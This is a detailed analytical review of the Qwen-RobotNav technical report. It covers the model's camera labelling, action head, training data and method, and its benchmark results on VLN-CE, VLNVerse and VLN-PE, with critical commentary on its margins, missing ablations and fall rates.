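### Labels in ordinary words

The language model now has to connect each group of visual tokens with a camera and a moment. Qwen3-VL encodes the order of its input, so with a fixed set of cameras a network could learn that the third picture in each group comes from the back. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes tokens from different cameras and times as indistinguishable without labels. But relying on order would fail on a robot with a different number of cameras, and Qwen-RobotNav has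 to work with one, four or six.

The Qwen team uses written labels to identify the time and camera for each picture. Each time step begins with a heading such as "Time step 1". Each camera's name, such as "Front View", then comes just before the tokens of its picture. A robot with six cameras also uses names such as "Front Right View". The software adds the command after the last time step.

Qwen3-VL already marked time in videos in a similar way, by putting a short text such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. Qwen-RobotNav counts steps instead of seconds and adds the camera names. Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, encoded each frame's time in the numbers that mark a token's position, but the Qwen team found that these numbers became too large and sparse in long videos.

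NavFoM had to learn during training what its special tokens for time and camera angle meant. Qwen-RobotNav uses ordinary words such as "left" and "front", which Qwen3-VL had already learned from many captions and descriptions. This should help most with camera combinations that are rare in the navigation data, because the model can rely on the ordinary meaning of "Back Right" where a special token would have had little training.

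The team also tried labelling cameras by angle, such as "right 90 degrees", and found that names worked slightly better. It attributes this to the names' richer associations, but gives no figures. Both kinds of label are ordinary text, so the comparison doesn't show how much text labels improve on special tokens like NavFoM's.

Each picture's label takes up a few text tokens, which do not count towards the visual budget B. This is negligible for a picture of 256 tokens, but a label may be about as long as a picture of 4 tokens. With a very long history, the total input can therefore be well above B.

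### Robot or car

For an indoor robot, the prompt begins "Imagine you are a robot programmed for navigation tasks", and for driving, it begins "Imagine you are a car programmed for autonomous driving". The network is the same in both cases.

According to the Qwen team, the word "car" prompts the model to use what it had already learned about traffic rules and road layouts, while "robot" prompts it to use its knowledge of indoor spaces. That is plausible, but the pictures alone would usually show whether the setting is a street or a hallway. A simpler explanation is that the opening sentence works as a label. Each version always accompanied one kind of path during training, so the model would have learned to produce long, smooth paths after the "car" sentence and short paths with sharp turns after the "robot" sentence. Swapping the sentences while keeping the same pictures would help to separate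 these explanations, but the team reports no such test.

*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* adds that supporting a new machine, such as a drone, would require only a new prompt. The network would need no new parts, but it would probably need new training examples, because a prompt can't convey how a machine moves if the training data contained nothing like it. The model could also guide a drone only at a fixed altitude, whatever the prompt, because each waypoint consists of a ground position and a heading, with no height.

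### From the last token to eight waypoints

Qwen3-VL answers questions by producing text one token at a time. To produce a path, Qwen-RobotNav runs the language model over the input sequence only once and passes the resulting numbers, called the final hidden state, to the new component, the action head. These numbers come from the last position in the sequence, which can draw on all the pictures, labels and words before it.

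The action head is a plain network of four layers with a width of 512. It outputs 24 numbers at once, three for each of the eight waypoints. In the 2-billion-parameter version, it would have about 1.6 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the total. The corresponding component of Qwen-VLA is about 700 times as large. The Qwen team kept the head small so that the language model would have to do most of the spatial reasoning and could use its general knowledge to do so.

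The team trained the small head to minimise squared error, so it shares NavFoM's weakness of averaging two equally good paths around a chair. In practice, the robot is rarely exactly in the middle, and it gets a new prediction after moving a little, which may make one path clearly better. If the two paths are still nearly equal, the robot could move hesitantly.

The 24 numbers are scaled values that the software has to convert to metres. For training, the team scaled the paths in each dataset to lie roughly between −1 and 1, and the software reverses this scaling after each prediction. If the scale were 2 metres for an indoor dataset and 40 metres for a driving dataset, an output of 0.5 would mean 1 metre indoors and 20 metres when driving. The software therefore has to apply the scale that matches the kind of task, and a new robot that belongs to none of the datasets still needs a suitable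 scale.

Qwen-RobotNav also has no separate output for "stop". The robot stops when the waypoints are at or near its current position. Models such as Uni-NaVid can output "stop" explicitly as one of their possible movements. The software around Qwen-RobotNav presumably needs a length threshold below which it treats a path as a stop.

### What "no change to the backbone" means

The Qwen team stresses that Qwen-RobotNav requires "zero architectural modification" to the Qwen3-VL backbone, meaning the vision encoder and the language model. This accurately describes the structure. The layers, the vocabulary and the treatment of positions are unchanged, the memory rule works on the pictures before they enter the network, and the labels are ordinary text. The action head is new, but it comes after the backbone. Software written to run Qwen3-VL quickly should therefore need little adaptation.

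The weights, the numbers inside those layers, did change. The team started from Qwen3-VL's weights and then trained the encoder, the language model and the action head together on navigation. By contrast, in the first stage of Qwen3-VL's own training, the team trained only the merger and froze everything else, so the language model's weights stayed the same.

If the team had frozen the backbone and trained only the action head, Qwen-RobotNav would still answer questions about images exactly as Qwen3-VL does. It would probably navigate worse, though, because the action head's 1.6 million parameters would have to extract a path from features not trained for navigation. Because the team trained all the weights, the network can learn to represent distances and free floor in a form that suits the action head, but it may lose some of its general ability. The team mixed questions about images into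 the training to limit that loss.

Published results for Qwen3-VL therefore do not carry over to Qwen-RobotNav, which may now be better or worse than its starting model at tasks such as reading signs or judging spatial relations. A robot that also needs Qwen3-VL's original abilities has to load a second set of weights or reach another model over a network.

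## Training data and training method

The Qwen team turned Qwen3-VL into a navigation model by training it on 15.6 million samples. A navigation sample contains a command and the pictures from one moment of a run and from earlier moments, and the correct answer is the next eight waypoints. A vision-language sample contains pictures and a question, and the correct answer is text. The counts in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* give the following shares:

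| Data | Samples | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 5.63 million | 36% | R2R and RxR routes |
| Driving | 3.2 million | 21% | nuScenes and OpenScene, two collections of recorded drives |
| Vision-language | about 2.2 million | 14% | Image questions and navigation questions |
| Object search | 2.0 million | 13% | Generated paths in scanned buildings |
| Person following | 1.49 million | 10% | EVT-Bench, a simulator benchmark |
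| Point goals | 0.98 million | 6% | Generated paths in scanned buildings |
| Generated video | 0.04 million | 0.3% | Clips from a text-to-video model |

The training software samples each dataset at its own rate to balance the tasks. The Qwen team does not list these rates, so readers cannot work out from the shares exactly how often the model was trained on each task.

### Why there are far more samples than routes

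The instruction-following data comes from about 10,000 recorded clips for R2R and 20,000 for RxR. Software moves a simulated robot along each correct route and saves a sample at every step. *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan et al., 2025) gives the average R2R route as 10 metres, which takes 40 steps of 25 centimetres, plus turns. The Qwen team then made several versions of the samples, with one camera or four, with edited pictures and with reworded commands. This produced about 150 samples per R2R clip and 210 per RxR clip.

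Neighbouring samples have the same command and nearly the same pictures and path, so the 5.63 million samples contain much less variety than the same number of unrelated samples would. They also come from relatively few buildings. Wei and colleagues took their R2R and RxR training data from 60 buildings in Matterport3D, a collection of 3D scans, and the Qwen team used the same collection. NavFoM's training set had 2.94 million samples from these two benchmarks. Much of the increase since then probably consists of new versions of old routes, which can help the model cope with unfamiliar wording or lighting but add no new floor plans.

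The driving total also counts multiple versions of the same stretch of driving. Each optional input, such as the route instruction, can be included or left out, so that the model learns to manage when some are missing. For NavFoM, Zhang and colleagues obtained 681,000 samples from the same two driving collections, about a fifth as many as the Qwen team.

The point-goal samples come in four groups. In 348,000 of them, the robot can move almost straight to the target, along a path no longer than 1.15 times the straight-line distance. Another 174,000 involve short detours around furniture, 400,000 involve long routes between rooms, and 62,000 are plain movement commands. The Qwen team calls this a curriculum in which the model first learns to move towards coordinates, then to avoid nearby obstacles and finally to search for a path between rooms. The team gives the number of samples in each group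 but no schedule for introducing them, so it is unclear how training enforces that order.

In the point-goal data, the steps in the training path shrink steadily within 1.5 metres of the target. This gives the model examples of slowing down, which it needs because it can stop only by predicting waypoints close to its current position. The team also kept all the turns and stops in this data but only 45% of the forward steps, because otherwise the correct answer for most samples would have been to go straight.

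The person-following data comes from the part of EVT-Bench in which the command describes one person and the simulator adds no distractors, so it gives the model little training in telling the right person from a similar one.

The team argues that training on all five tasks together builds a shared ability to plan paths, but it does not compare the model with versions trained on one task each. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for NavFoM. Adding data from other tasks raised its success rate from 10.3% to 45.2% in object search and from 12.6% to 62.0% in person following. These gains probably overstate the benefit of mixing tasks. The training data for both tasks came mostly from one camera, while the tests used four, so the data from other tasks also added the multi-camera examples that were missing.

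### Search paths from a floor plan

For object search, the Qwen team generated exploratory paths rather than shortest paths, which are poor examples of searching because a robot cannot follow them without knowing where the object is.

The software starts with the simulator's top-down map of a building and marks where the robot can move. It keeps the largest connected area and cleans up the edges. Then it thins the area to a line one pixel wide that runs down the middle of the corridors and rooms. This line, called the skeleton, forms a network of branches and junctions. The software removes short stray branches, which would otherwise create junctions where there is no real choice of route.

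Next, the software picks a random starting point and a random goal on the skeleton. The simulated robot follows the skeleton and takes a random branch at each junction. At a dead end, it turns back and tries another branch, until it reaches the one that contains the goal. The software then smooths the path into a curve with a point every 25 centimetres. The path stays clear of the walls because the skeleton runs midway between them.

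The software chooses an object only after it has a path. It turns the robot to face a random direction at the end of the path and passes the camera image to a vision-language model, which looks for a prominent object within reach. If the model finds one, such as an armchair, the object's name goes into a command like "find and reach the armchair". If not, the software discards the path.

This method produces commands for any object the vision-language model can name. NavFoM's search data came from successful runs by an older search program, L3MVN, and covered a fixed list of categories such as sofas, chairs and beds. The Qwen team also used object labels from HM3D-OVON, a benchmark on which it later tested the model.

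The weakness is that the simulated robot chooses where to search without regard to the object. At a junction between a kitchen and a bathroom, it is as likely to try the bathroom first when the command mentions a mug as when it mentions a towel. The model can learn from these paths to search thoroughly, turn back at dead ends and stop at the right object, but it would have to learn where to look first from Qwen3-VL's earlier training or from other data. Random choices also give the model conflicting answers for nearly identical pictures, which is a problem for an action head that tends to average them.

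*Hydra-Nav* (2026), a paper on another object-search model, reports that training on exploration paths led to a higher success rate but a lower SPL than training on shortest paths. The Qwen team likewise attributes its model's long search routes to the skeleton paths.

### Paths from generated video

Simulators need 3D scans of buildings, and their pictures do not look quite real. The Qwen team therefore built a second pipeline that needs no scan. It has five stages:

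1. A language model writes a description of a first-person video and a matching navigation command. The descriptions combine 12 kinds of place, such as a hospital or a street, with 7 complications, such as a crowd or a person who disappears from view and comes back. The team used 29 of the 84 possible combinations.
2. A text-to-video model turns each description into a clip of about five seconds.
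3. A vision-language model checks the clip. For a route, it checks whether the scene stays consistent, the movement matches the command and the camera stops at the goal without hitting anything. For person following, it also checks that the person stays visible enough and keeps the same appearance.
4. Another model estimates depth and the camera's position in every frame. Software converts these estimates into a path on the ground, with a distance forward, a distance sideways and a heading relative to the first frame.
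5. A set of rules removes paths that no robot could follow, for example because the camera jumps, shakes or hardly moves.

The fourth stage is the hardest to trust because the generated scene's size in metres is estimated from how large things usually are. If the estimate makes a whole path 20% too long, the path still looks smooth and can pass the final check.

The 40,000 samples are also too few to matter much, unless training uses them far more often than their number suggests. Five-second clips can show how to get around a crowd but not how to follow a long route. NavFoM had 2.03 million samples from real YouTube videos, with computer-generated commands and estimated paths. The Qwen team lists no such data, so it depends mainly on edited simulator images for realistic indoor pictures.

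### Varying the pictures, the words and the robot

The team made those edited images by running simulator pictures through Qwen-Image-Edit, with a prompt to turn each one into a realistic photograph and preserve the layout. The edited pictures have more natural light and materials, but the correct path stays the same only if the editor leaves doors and furniture in place. The editor also seems to treat each picture separately, so a brown rug could come out red one step later, and the team reports no check for this. Such changes could make it harder for the navigation model to recognise a landmark it has already passed.

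A language model also wrote three new versions of each route command. It had to keep every direction and the position of each landmark, but change the sentence structure and verbs and replace some nouns with synonyms or more general words. For example, "Wait just past the black doormat" might become "Stop right after the dark mat".

The simulated camera also varies in height (0.5 to 1.5 metres), horizontal field of view (90 to 120 degrees) and aspect ratio (4:3 to 2:1). A wider view includes more doors at the sides but makes everything in the middle smaller. The doormat shrinks from about 51 pixels wide at 90 degrees to about 30 at 120. Wei and colleagues give the standard VLN-CE camera a field of view of 79 degrees, which is below the training range.

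The team also replayed paths at different speeds. Normal-speed paths use steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 15 degrees, while slow paths use steps of 5 to 25 centimetres. If each waypoint corresponds to one step, eight waypoints cover 2 metres at normal speed and 40 centimetres at the slowest. The model therefore has to estimate the robot's pace from earlier pictures.

### What the training minimises

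Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Qwen-RobotNav's loss has two parts:

loss = squared waypoint error + λ × next-token loss

The first part of the loss applies only to navigation samples. It squares the differences between the 24 predicted numbers and the correct ones, after scaling. The second part applies only to vision-language samples and is the usual loss for language models, which is larger when the model gave the correct next token a lower probability. The Qwen team set λ to 1, so both parts have equal weight.

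The waypoint loss and the next-token loss have equal weight but may not influence training equally, because their scales differ. If each of the 24 predicted numbers is off by 0.1, the squared errors add up to 0.24 and average 0.01. The technical report's formula uses the sum, but its text describes a mean, which is 24 times smaller. By comparison, the next-token loss is 0.69 when the model gives a correct token a probability of 50%. Zhang and colleagues multiplied NavFoM's waypoint loss by 10 because it tended to be small. The Qwen team reports no test of other weights, so it is hard to know whether 1 is a good choice.

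Every sample also gets its own random visual settings:

| Setting | Range during training |
|---|---|
| Token budget B | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Temporal decay γ | 1 to 3 |
| Weight of the front camera | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Minimum tokens per picture | 1 to 8 |
| Maximum tokens per picture | 128 to 256 |
| Choice of moments | "Random" or "latest", with equal probability |

The other cameras have their own ranges. Because the settings vary during training, the model can't learn to depend on one combination, and a caller can later change them without retraining. The report's main text claims that the model works with settings inside these ranges and moderately beyond them, which is more believable than the abstract's claim of "any inference-time configuration". Even treating old and new pictures equally (γ = 0) falls outside the range.

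The software draws the settings without regard to the task. A person-following sample is as likely to come with pictures from random moments as with the latest ones, although the team considers old pictures mostly noise in that task. The model therefore learns to work with many settings, but it gets no extra training on the combination meant to suit each task. If a well-chosen setting helps, it is because the pictures contain more of the information the model needs.

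Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 2,816 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 44 hours on 64 of them. With 256 samples per update, one pass through the data would take about 61,000 updates. The new action head had a learning rate five times that of the rest of the network, so its weights could change faster. NavFoM took 4,032 H100 hours for 12.7 million samples, so Qwen-RobotNav took less computing time to train despite having more data. The 2,816-hour figure appears to cover only this training run, not editing the pictures, generating the videos or training the original Qwen3-VL.

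### Learning only from correct routes

Imitation learning trains a model to copy correct behaviour. The training data shows the situations that an expert gets into, but a model in use makes mistakes and gets into others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this well-known weakness in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In the samples for the doormat command, the robot is always on the correct route, so none shows it in the wrong room, where it should turn round.

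The problem grows quickly with the length of the route. Suppose that at each of T steps, a model has a small probability ε of leaving the route, and that it never finds its way back. The expected number of steps off the route is then about

ε × T² / 2

If ε is 0.1%, this is 5 steps on a 100-step route and 20 on a 200-step route. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes this quadratic growth as the worst case, and a robot that notices its mistake and recovers does better.

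Some of the Qwen team's data should help the robot recover from mistakes. A point goal has a correct path from any position, and the team varied the robot's starting direction. The search paths include turning back at dead ends. Written routes are the main concern, because the software always moves the robot along the correct path when recording these examples.

The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and his co-authors proposed. Researchers let the partly trained model steer, ask an expert for the correct move in each situation it reaches, add these examples to the data and train again. In a simulator, the expert can be a program that computes the shortest path. Wei and colleagues added 240,000 such samples to StreamVLN's training data. The model succeeded on 56.4% of R2R runs with them and 50.2% without. *VbotNav-0* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger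 effect for a robot that follows a supplied route indoors and outdoors, whose success rate was 55.0% with DAgger data and 38.0% without.

Qwen-RobotNav's training, as the technical report describes it, included no DAgger data. This is a little surprising because Jiazhao Zhang's earlier model NaVid got about 180,000 of its 510,000 samples from DAgger, according to *NaVid* (2024). *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) raises one possible objection to the method, which is that the corrections can contradict the command. If the robot has walked past a door, the expert turns back, while the command may still read "walk straight". The Qwen team gives no reason for leaving DAgger out.

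The report also does not describe any reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole runs and training strengthens the choices that led to good results. *GN0* (2026) describes a navigation model trained first on DAgger data and then with reinforcement learning, and Robostral Navigate, a competing model, also uses reinforcement learning. Qwen-RobotNav might well gain from either method, especially on long routes.

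### Does vision-language data prevent a collapse?

The vision-language data has three parts. About 1 million samples are general tasks, mostly questions about pictures and charts, along with some 178,000 in which the model locates an object. Another 873,000 are navigation tasks, in which the model decides what the robot should do at a turning point, summarizes the journey, describes the current views, reports progress through the command or explains the next move. The remaining 362,000 are multiple-choice tasks in which the model picks the next position from marked options. These come from other navigation datasets and add many routes and commands beyond those in R2R and RxR.

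The team gave a vision-language model the correct move, then had it write the answers about progress and reasons. Its explanations may therefore justify a known answer instead of showing how to find it from the pictures. Qwen-RobotNav does not write such explanations before it predicts a path, so training on them can help navigation only through the weights that both kinds of task share.

The Qwen team writes that models trained only on paths tend to collapse into "reactive action sequences" and lose their general spatial reasoning, and that the vision-language samples prevent this. The abstract describes the collapse as "observed", but the report gives no result for a model trained without the vision-language data. Its experiments vary the amount of navigation data, the token budget and the temporal decay.

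When Tan and colleagues trained their own model without question-answering data, its success rate fell from 55.0% to 45.8% (from 142 to 118 of 258 runs). Their questions were closely tied to the task, such as where a robot may walk and whether a proposed path is correct, so the result supports the Qwen team's navigation questions more than its general ones. *Hydra-Nav* reports only a slight drop from removing general image questions. The type of data also seems to matter. When Wei and colleagues replaced some of StreamVLN's video questions with documents that mix text and pictures, keeping the total amount of data the same, success on R2R rose from 50.8% to 52.8%.

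It is therefore plausible that vision-language data improves Qwen-RobotNav, but a loss of nine points or fewer is not a collapse. The Qwen team could settle this by training the 2-billion-parameter version on paths alone and testing it with unfamiliar commands.

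## Instruction-following tests in simulated buildings

Route following makes up the largest share of Qwen-RobotNav's training data and has the most published results for comparison. The Qwen team tested the model on three simulator benchmarks, VLN-CE, VLNVerse and VLN-PE, which differ mainly in how much of the robot's body they simulate.

### How a VLN-CE run works

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) introduced VLN-CE, short for vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments, as a more realistic version of an older test. In the older test, the simulated robot jumped between fixed points, 2.25 metres apart on average, where a camera had taken panoramas. A route took four to six jumps, and the robot could not bump into anything. VLN-CE uses the same routes and commands in Habitat, a simulator in which the robot can go to any free spot on the floor. A route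 there takes about 56 movements. Picking a random direction and walking straight ahead succeeded on 16.3% of runs in the older test and about 3% in VLN-CE.

The buildings are 90 Matterport3D scans. About 23% of the R2R routes could not be transferred, mostly because a hole in the scan or a piece of furniture cut the path in two. The simulated robot is a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres across, so it fits through gaps that would stop many real robots.

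At the start of a run, the robot gets the written command and its first camera images, but no map, position or compass heading. The standard movements are to go forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, and stop. Qwen-RobotNav predicts waypoints, so other software presumably converts them into these movements. The run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.

Researchers usually report results on the val-unseen split, whose buildings do not appear in the training routes. *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 1,839 R2R runs and 3,669 English RxR runs from this split. RxR also has commands in Hindi and Telugu. The Qwen team calls RxR multilingual but gives a single score for it, without a breakdown by language, so the score is not evidence that the model can follow commands in Hindi. The score is probably for English, since *GlanceNav* lists it beside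 its own English results.

### The scores, and how large the lead is

The table gives success rates and SPL in per cent. Most figures come from *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, but those for single-camera NavFoM and CorrectNav come from Dao and colleagues. CorrectNav is an earlier model that the Qwen team left out of its comparison.

| Cameras | Model | R2R SR | R2R SPL | RxR SR | RxR SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
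| One | Uni-NaVid | 47.0 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 40.9 |
| One | NavFoM | 56.2 | 51.2 | 57.4 | 49.4 |
| One | StreamVLN | 56.9 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| One | DualVLN | 64.3 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 51.8 |
| One | CorrectNav | 65.1 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 63.3 |
| One | Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 66.9 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| One | Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 65.7 | 59.6 | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| Panoramic | NavFoM | 61.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 56.2 |
| Panoramic | ABot-N0 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 |
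| Panoramic | OmniNav | 69.5 | 66.1 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| Panoramic | Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 75.2 | 65.0 |
| Panoramic | Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 72.1 | 66.6 | 76.5 | 65.7 |

With panoramic cameras, the 8-billion-parameter model has the best score in every column, though its margin varies by rival. On R2R it leads NavFoM by 10.4 points, ABot-N0 by 5.7 and OmniNav by 2.6. On RxR the leads are 12.1, 7.2 and 2.9 points. The Qwen team includes OmniNav in its table, but when discussing the results it quotes only the margins over NavFoM and ABot-N0. The 4-billion-parameter model only matches OmniNav's success rate on R2R and takes less direct routes, with an SPL 2.5 points lower.

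Chance could account for some of the smaller gaps. On R2R, which has 1,839 runs, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1 point. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points if their errors are unrelated, and the 2.6-point lead over OmniNav is less than twice that. R2R also has about three commands per route, so its runs cover only about 600 different routes. On RxR, which has twice as many runs, a 2.9-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

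On R2R, the panoramic 8-billion-parameter model came within 3 metres of the goal at some point in 78.5% of runs, compared with 72.1% for NavFoM. It reached the goal but failed to stop there in 6.4% of runs, compared with 10.4% for NavFoM. So about 6 points of its lead over NavFoM come from finding the goal more often and 4 from stopping at the right moment, which is a good result for a model with no separate "stop" output.

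With one camera, Qwen-RobotNav's lead depends on which model it is compared with, especially on RxR. The Qwen team reports that its 8-billion-parameter model leads DualVLN by 12.0 points on that benchmark. Its lead over CorrectNav is only 4.1 points in success rate and 0.2 in SPL. On R2R, CorrectNav has a slightly lower success rate than both sizes of Qwen-RobotNav but a higher SPL. The comparison by Dao and colleagues also includes higher single-camera success rates, such as Efficient-VLN's 73.2% on R2R and 75.6% on RxR.

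Qwen-RobotNav compares less well on nDTW, which scores how closely a robot's path matches the intended route. On RxR, single-camera Qwen-RobotNav-8B scores 69.9 and DualVLN scores 70.0, although Qwen-RobotNav reaches the goal far more often. CorrectNav scores 75.2, higher than even the panoramic Qwen-RobotNav's 72.5. One possible reason is that RxR routes are often not the shortest way to the goal, as Dao and colleagues point out, so a robot that takes a shortcut can succeed with a high SPL while ignoring part of the command. Checking whether Qwen-RobotNav does this would require its individual paths, not just the averages. In following the route, its lead over earlier single-camera models is much smaller than the success rates suggest, and may not exist.

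Going from one camera to four raises the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate by 6.4 points on R2R and 3.1 on RxR. The extra cameras do not explain the model's strength on RxR, however, because with only one camera it still beats four-camera NavFoM there by 9 points. The "panoramic" category includes models with different numbers of cameras; ABot-N0, for example, has only three.

Qwen-RobotNav does better on RxR than on R2R, which is a little surprising because RxR has longer routes, and StreamVLN and DualVLN do worse on it. This may be because RxR commands mention more landmarks, which gives the model more chances to check where it is, or because the Qwen team used almost three times as many training samples from RxR as from R2R.

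Small differences between published scores deserve some caution, because research groups copy scores from one another and the model versions do not always match. NaVid's success rate on RxR is 45.7% in the Qwen team's table and 23.8% in Dao and colleagues' table. The lower figure probably comes from a version that was not trained on RxR routes. The Qwen team lists InternVLA-N1 as a single-camera model that scores 58.2% on R2R, but *ABot-N0* gives the same score for a version that also uses a depth sensor.

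### What stays familiar in an unseen building

The Qwen team trained the model on the R2R and RxR training routes and tested it on other routes from the same two collections. The test buildings are new to the model, but they were recorded with the same kind of scanner and rendered in the same simulator as the training buildings, and people wrote the commands under the same instructions. A high score is good evidence that the model can follow a written route through a scanned building it has not seen before, but weaker evidence that it can navigate a warehouse or a hospital, or follow commands from people who write differently.

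There are also few buildings to test on. Training uses about 60 of the 90 scans, which leaves at most 30 for all the test splits together. Researchers have reported scores on val-unseen since 2020, and they also use it to make decisions about their models. Krantz and colleagues used val-unseen results to choose when to stop training, and described this as common practice. The Qwen team compared visual settings on 500 of the R2R runs in val-unseen. Repeated choices of this kind tend to raise scores slightly, both for Qwen-RobotNav and for its rivals.

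A model may be able to complete some runs without the command. When Krantz and colleagues trained Seq2Seq without commands, it succeeded on 17% of runs, compared with 20% for the full model. Routes in these buildings follow patterns that a model can learn, such as leading out of one room and ending in another. Qwen-RobotNav's 72.1% is far above what a model could plausibly achieve from such patterns alone, but some of its successes may still depend little on the commands. Running it with the commands removed or swapped would show how many, but the Qwen team reports no such test.

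The scans are also static, so no people walk through them and no doors close. Each forward movement covers exactly 25 centimetres unless something is in the way, whereas a real robot's wheels slip and its legs land unevenly. VLN-CE therefore can't measure how the model copes with people in its path or with a robot that doesn't follow the path exactly.

### VLNVerse: new homes and solid objects

The VLNVerse benchmark tests the model in less familiar buildings. Lin, Li and colleagues (*VLNVerse*, 2025) built it from 263 hand-made virtual homes and reserved 53 of them for the final test. The Qwen team does not list these homes among its training data, so the model's results on this benchmark are zero-shot.

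The benchmark runs on Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, which calculates how objects move and collide. The robot has a body with a set height and width, and a controller moves it step by step. Objects have mass and friction, so if the robot hits a chair, the collision can push the chair away and deflect the robot. Lin and colleagues plan the correct routes with enough clearance for the robot's body.

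The commands are either detailed, describing the route step by step, or coarse, describing only the destination. In the doormat example, a coarse command would specify the black doormat but not which door to take. AI models wrote the commands from videos of the routes and lists of the objects in each home, and human volunteers then checked them.

| Model | Detailed SR | Detailed SPL | Coarse SR | Coarse SPL |
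|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-N1 | 28.95 | 25.00 | 17.51 | 16.54 |
| Uni-NaVid | 45.74 | 26.91 | 29.68 | 13.47 |
| NavFoM | 51.59 | 32.40 | 38.02 | 23.15 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 62.61 | 56.22 | 41.25 | 37.37 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 63.75 | 57.93 | 46.59 | 41.54 |
| People | 86.00 | 68.60 | 77.20 | 62.50 |

Qwen-RobotNav clearly outperforms the other models. It also does much better than the smaller models that Lin and colleagues trained on VLNVerse itself, the best of which succeeded on 37.72% of detailed commands. These results are probably the best simulator evidence that its ability to follow routes carries over to new buildings.

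People outscore Qwen-RobotNav-8B by about 22 points with detailed commands and 31 with coarse ones. When the route description is missing, people's scores fall by about 9 points and the model's by about 17. The model seems to depend heavily on being told the way, and to be much weaker at working out where a described place is likely to be.

The difference in SPL is harder to interpret. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average credit per success, which is 0.91 for Qwen-RobotNav-8B with detailed commands, 0.80 for people and 0.63 for NavFoM. Yet NavFoM's paths were only about 5% longer than Qwen-RobotNav's on average (8.58 metres against 8.16). Either NavFoM's successful runs were long and its failed runs short, or the two sets of scores may have been calculated slightly differently. The 12-point lead in success rate does not depend on this, so it is safer to quote than the 25-point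 lead in SPL.

The benchmark also has some connection to the Qwen team, so it is not a fully independent check. Gengze Zhou, one of Qwen-RobotNav's project leads, is a co-author of *VLNVerse*, and Lin and colleagues thank Jiazhao Zhang for the NavFoM and Uni-NaVid results. Zhang built those two models, which probably helped them to be tested fairly.

A more serious gap is that the Qwen team's table omits the collision rate, VLNVerse's measure of how often the robot hits something. The table includes the other five measures that Lin and colleagues report for NavFoM and Uni-NaVid, but it is unclear how often Qwen-RobotNav hit things. A model that succeeds more often can also collide more. With detailed commands, NavFoM had more successes than Uni-NaVid but also a higher collision rate (19.35 against 12.04).

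Success rates can depend heavily on how a test treats collisions. Lin and colleagues also tested agents that used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with no navigation training. In a lenient version of the test, the robot jumped from waypoint to waypoint, skipping past any obstacles in between. In a strict version, a run failed as soon as a collision with an obstacle knocked the robot 10 centimetres out of place. One agent's success rate fell from 25.5% in the lenient version to 16.7% in the strict one. Qwen-RobotNav has learned to plan paths around furniture, so its success rate would probably fall less, but the Qwen team does not say whether a collision ended a run in its own test.

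### VLN-PE: the same routes with a robot's body

*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLN-PE, which keeps the R2R routes and the Matterport3D buildings but replaces the cylinder with simulated models of real robots, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled ones. Volunteers filled holes in the scanned floors so that the legged robots would not get stuck. The simulated robots could not climb stairs reliably, so the researchers removed every route with stairs, which left 1,347 of the 1,839 val-unseen runs.

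In the full version of VLN-PE, trained controllers move the robot's legs or wheels, and the robot can fall over or get stuck. Wang and colleagues found that the success rate of models built for VLN-CE fell by 34%, in relative terms, in these settings. A drop of that size would reduce a success rate of 65.7% to about 43%. Performance also depended on the height of the camera, which differs between robots. Models that used only colour images, as Qwen-RobotNav does, got much worse in dim light, while those that also used a depth sensor were more reliable.

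The Qwen team used an easier version of VLN-PE with what it calls the flash controller, which separates route planning from control of the robot's legs. The simulator seems to carry out the planned movement without simulating each step of the robot's walk. This leaves out stumbling, drifting off the path and camera shake from walking. The Qwen team reasonably presents this as a more direct test of spatial reasoning, but it removes much of what makes VLN-PE harder than VLN-CE. InternVLA-N1 scores slightly higher on this version than on VLN-CE (60.4% against 58.2%), perhaps because the stairs are gone.

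Qwen-RobotNav-8B succeeded on 65.5% of runs, about 5 points more than InternVLA-N1, and its SPL was 61.2%, compared with 54.9% for InternVLA-N1. The 4-billion-parameter version matched InternVLA-N1's success rate, at 60.3%.

Qwen-RobotNav also fell much more often than InternVLA-N1. The fall rate was 4.05% for the larger version and 3.83% for the smaller one, compared with 0.45% for InternVLA-N1. Over 1,347 runs, that is about 55 falls for the larger version and 6 for InternVLA-N1. The Qwen team does not discuss this difference. If the simulator does not model the robot's steps, the falls may come from the paths themselves, for example from passing too close to furniture or an edge. VLNVerse's collision rate, which is missing, would help to check this explanation. A fall in the simulator only counts as a failed run, but a fall by a real robot could break the machine or injure somebody, so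 a user might reasonably prefer InternVLA-N1 despite its lower success rate.

A newer benchmark, *HumanoidVLN* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), includes walking in the simulation. It tested four navigation models, not including Qwen-RobotNav, on four simulated humanoid robots. JanusVLN did best, succeeding on 43.55% of runs on average. Its success rate on VLN-CE is 60.5% for R2R and 56.2% for RxR, but the routes differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of walking. The models' ranking is more informative. DualVLN, also tested, beats JanusVLN on both parts of VLN-CE but had a lower average on the humanoids, so a lead of a few points on VLN-CE can evidently disappear once the robot has to walk.

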